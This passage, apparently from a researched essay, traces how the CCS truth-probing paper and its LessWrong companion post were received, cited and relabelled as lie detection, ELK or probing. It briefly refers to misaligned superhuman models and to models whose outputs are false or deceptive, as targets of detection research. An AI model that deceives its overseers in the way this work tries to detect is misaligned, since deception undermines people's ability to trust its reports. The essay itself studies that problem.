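In a reply to Chan's review, a commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, judged the reception more harshly. The commenter wrote that many people "dramatically overrated the empirical results", misunderstood what the researchers had done and why it worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. The commenter considered the post's ideas good and somewhat original, and called the post "certainly the best presentation" of such ideas at the time, but argued that they got "vastly more traction" than they otherwise would have because people had far too favorable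 an impression of the experiments.

Another commenter gave three more reasons for the success of CCS: ELK was still new and exciting, interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) was arguably the leading area of alignment research, and CCS expressed "truth" in a clear mathematical form. The commenter thought the last would appeal to people on LessWrong, a site about human rationality, who would like their interest in truth to help with alignment too.

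Some evidence supports the first reason. ARC had published its ELK report almost exactly a year before the post and had then run a prize contest. LessWrong's index lists several proposals from early 2022, such as "ELK Proposal: Thinking Via A Human Imitator". After proposals like these, a method that ran on real models and gave measurable results was likely to get attention.

One participant in the discussion disputed the second reason, arguing that training a probe to separate true from false doesn't help anyone understand the model beyond that. This person preferred to call CCS "model internals research". That may be a better name, but the paper could still have benefited from the fashion even if it wasn't strictly part of it.

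The third reason fits what another reader remembered. In a later review of Scott Emmons's argument that contrast pairs drive the results, this reader wrote that the loss function "had some mystique". They had mostly hoped that building properties of truth into the loss would lead to a robust measure of what a model thinks is true. Emmons's post made them less excited about CCS because it showed that clustering gets almost the same accuracy without that loss. The first version of Burns and colleagues' paper already included those clustering results, so this reader had probably missed them or not seen what they implied.

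These explanations could all be true at once, and none of the commenters gave data. Chan agreed that people had overrated the results, but thought this was no worse than with other work that "went viral" in the alignment community. Someone, apparently Greenblatt again, replied that the misconceptions about CCS seemed to have had a much larger lasting impact, probably because the ideas had held up.

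### The forum's vote and the links to the post

Chan's review also allowed users to vote on Burns's post in the final phase of LessWrong's annual review, because posts needed at least one review and Chan's was the only one it had. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists the post in 50th place, the last place to receive special recognition. Of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, 168 reached the final vote, and 161 of those got a positive score.

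The post did well in the vote. The 333 voters could rate a post as good, important or extremely important, but these ratings don't distinguish approval of Burns's plan from approval of his experiments. Someone who admired the paper also had no better way to show it than to vote for the post.

The page for Burns's post also lists other forum posts and comments that link to it. The 29 entries include 18 distinct posts, 8 comments, and 3 duplicates of posts that were published on two forums. Nineteen of the 29 entries date from before May 2023, and the last is from April 2024.

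Some of these posts build directly on the work, such as a January 2023 request for ideas on extending the paper and a post about finding concepts in AlphaZero, a system that plays board games. Others are about the alignment field as a whole. The three with the most points, over 300 each, are *Cyborgism*, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* and *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. So people soon cited the post in arguments about research priorities.

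Less prominent work sometimes mattered more to people who wanted to use CCS. An August 2023 post, which got 6 points, reported that CCS works less well when one answer is correct much more often than the other. Canavan and colleagues also studied such unbalanced data in 2026, with the more complicated results described earlier.

### How eight later papers describe CCS

Researchers have continued to use CCS in academic papers. The table covers eight papers from 2023 to 2026, chosen because each tests, modifies or builds on CCS. It leaves out papers that only cite CCS in passing, which are probably much more numerous. The selection gives examples of how researchers use CCS, but it can't show how common any use is. Because such work requires engaging with the method, the selection probably also makes readers of the original paper look more careful than they usually are.

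| Work | Year | Name for the task | Main interest in CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 2023 | Lie detection | Whether consistency can identify truth |
| Bashkansky and colleagues | 2023 | Lie detection | Naming the groups without labels |
| Fry and colleagues | 2023 | None in the title, which names CCS itself | What the loss function does |
| *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* | 2023 | Knowledge discovery | Whether it finds other prominent features |
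| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* | 2023 | ELK | Recovering right answers when outputs are wrong |
| Schouten and Bloem | 2025 | Probing | The random start and the role of each loss |
| Wen and colleagues | 2025 | Elicitation | A baseline for their own method |
| Canavan and colleagues | 2026 | Elicitation | Whether it works on less convenient datasets |

Two other papers on Chan's list of follow-up work refer to truth in their titles: *The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, and *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Kevin Liu and colleagues, whose subtitle includes "internal representations of truthfulness". So researchers have described the same method in at least five ways.

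The choice of name matters because each name implies a different standard of success. "Probing" is the least demanding, since it requires only that some property can be read off the activations. To discover truth, a probe must pick out the statements that are true. To discover a model's knowledge, it must track the model's own view, even where that view is wrong, and not anyone else's opinion. A lie detector must find the model's belief and also show that the model is asserting something that contradicts it. The experiments in the ICLR paper measured agreement with correct answers, which is closest to the standard for truth. Neither the paper nor the post reports testing CCS on models that lie, so "lie detection" describes more than either one reports.

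The ELK label also no longer always implies ARC's worst-case standard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes ELK as looking for patterns in a network's activations that "robustly track the true state of the world" even when the output is false or misleading. Researchers can measure this in experiments, and it is close to how Burns approached the problem in the post. EleutherAI also named its project building on CCS after ARC's problem.

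Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *Discussion*, the forum companion to their critical paper, that CCS aims at "an ELK-style problem". They report polling five of their paper's six authors, who put about 70% on the view that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful. Like Burns, they published a paper for one audience and a more personal post for another, a practice Chan would soon recommend. Companion posts existed before CCS, though, so there is no particular reason to think they got the idea from Burns.

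In a later talk on the same research, one of these authors introduced CCS as a consistency check for cases where nobody has labels. The speaker made a minor error in calling it "a piece of work from OpenAI". Burns later worked there, but he and his coauthors did the CCS research at Berkeley and Peking University.

The post's most important caveat is that a probe may find what a human would say. Two of the eight papers address this most directly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* does so in experiments on the opinions of a character called Alice, and the 2026 study by Canavan and colleagues uses distracting opinions about mathematics problems. Wen and colleagues also provide evidence from a task of guessing bloggers' gender, but they were testing their own method. The other papers mostly deal with problems that readers could find in the ICLR paper alone, such as the unknown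 sign of the probe and the closeness of clustering to CCS.

### Did publishing two texts change how people read them?

Nobody seems to have collected the evidence needed to show that academic readers took their understanding from the paper and alignment researchers took theirs from the post. The best evidence would be reactions from the eight days when the paper was online and the post was not. If people worried less about human opinion during that time than similar readers did afterwards, the post probably made a difference. Chan reports reactions from OpenAI's team and Yudkowsky but gives no dates for them. A survey could also have compared people who had read only one of the texts.

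A later paper's citation of the post would be weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because people cite texts they have barely read and omit texts that influenced them. It is more informative to check whether later papers use ideas that Burns presented in only one of the two texts.

In his second article, Robert_AIZI disagrees with Burns's suggestion in the post that GPT-n might have only three truth-like features, one each for a human, an honest superhuman system and a misaligned superhuman system. His criticisms of the 71% accuracy and the misleading prefix come from the paper's tables, so he evidently used both texts.

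The post also seems to have influenced what Fabien Roger chose to measure in his follow-up experiments. His estimate of how many bits it would take to choose the right truth-like direction makes sense mainly as a response to the post, where Burns had guessed a much smaller number. This is stronger evidence of influence than a shared opinion would be.

Other apparent traces of the post are less reliable. The expression "truth-like" appears often in the post, but Burns also used it in a Twitter thread summarizing the paper. In the same thread he compared CCS to classifying statements from recordings of a person's brain activity, so the image of mind reading also reached people that way. With the long interview Burns gave, published in January 2023, readers had at least four presentations to choose from, and many probably saw the Twitter thread first because it was the shortest.

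A later paper's use of the ELK label does not show that its authors had read the post. The ICLR paper cites ELK, and its conference page lists "AI alignment" as a keyword. EleutherAI, for example, could have made the connection from the paper, from ARC's report or from conversations with other researchers.

Burns's post got far more points and comments on LessWrong than a bare link to the paper did, but this isn't a clean comparison of the two presentations. The post appeared only a day after the link, and the list of links suggests that the single comment under the link pointed readers to the post. The post therefore probably drew away some of the link's discussion. People may also have voted for it because Burns was there to answer questions. The timing was good for both, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week before the preprint and many people had just become much more interested in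 whether language models tell the truth.

Even if the post did change opinions, it isn't clear in which direction. Burns's caveats could have lowered expectations, as Chan's praise suggests. But his plan for superhuman models also tied a modest improvement in accuracy to a much larger goal, and the impressive-looking results made the plan seem more practical. This would explain how a community with access to the caveats could still overrate the experiments. A fairer test would compare CCS with similar papers that had no companion post, though even that could mislead, because researchers who write such posts may have more exciting ideas to begin with.

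The differences between the texts can't explain why some readers mistakenly thought the consistency loss was responsible for the accuracy of CCS. They could have got that idea from either text, because Burns made the logic of negation central to both.
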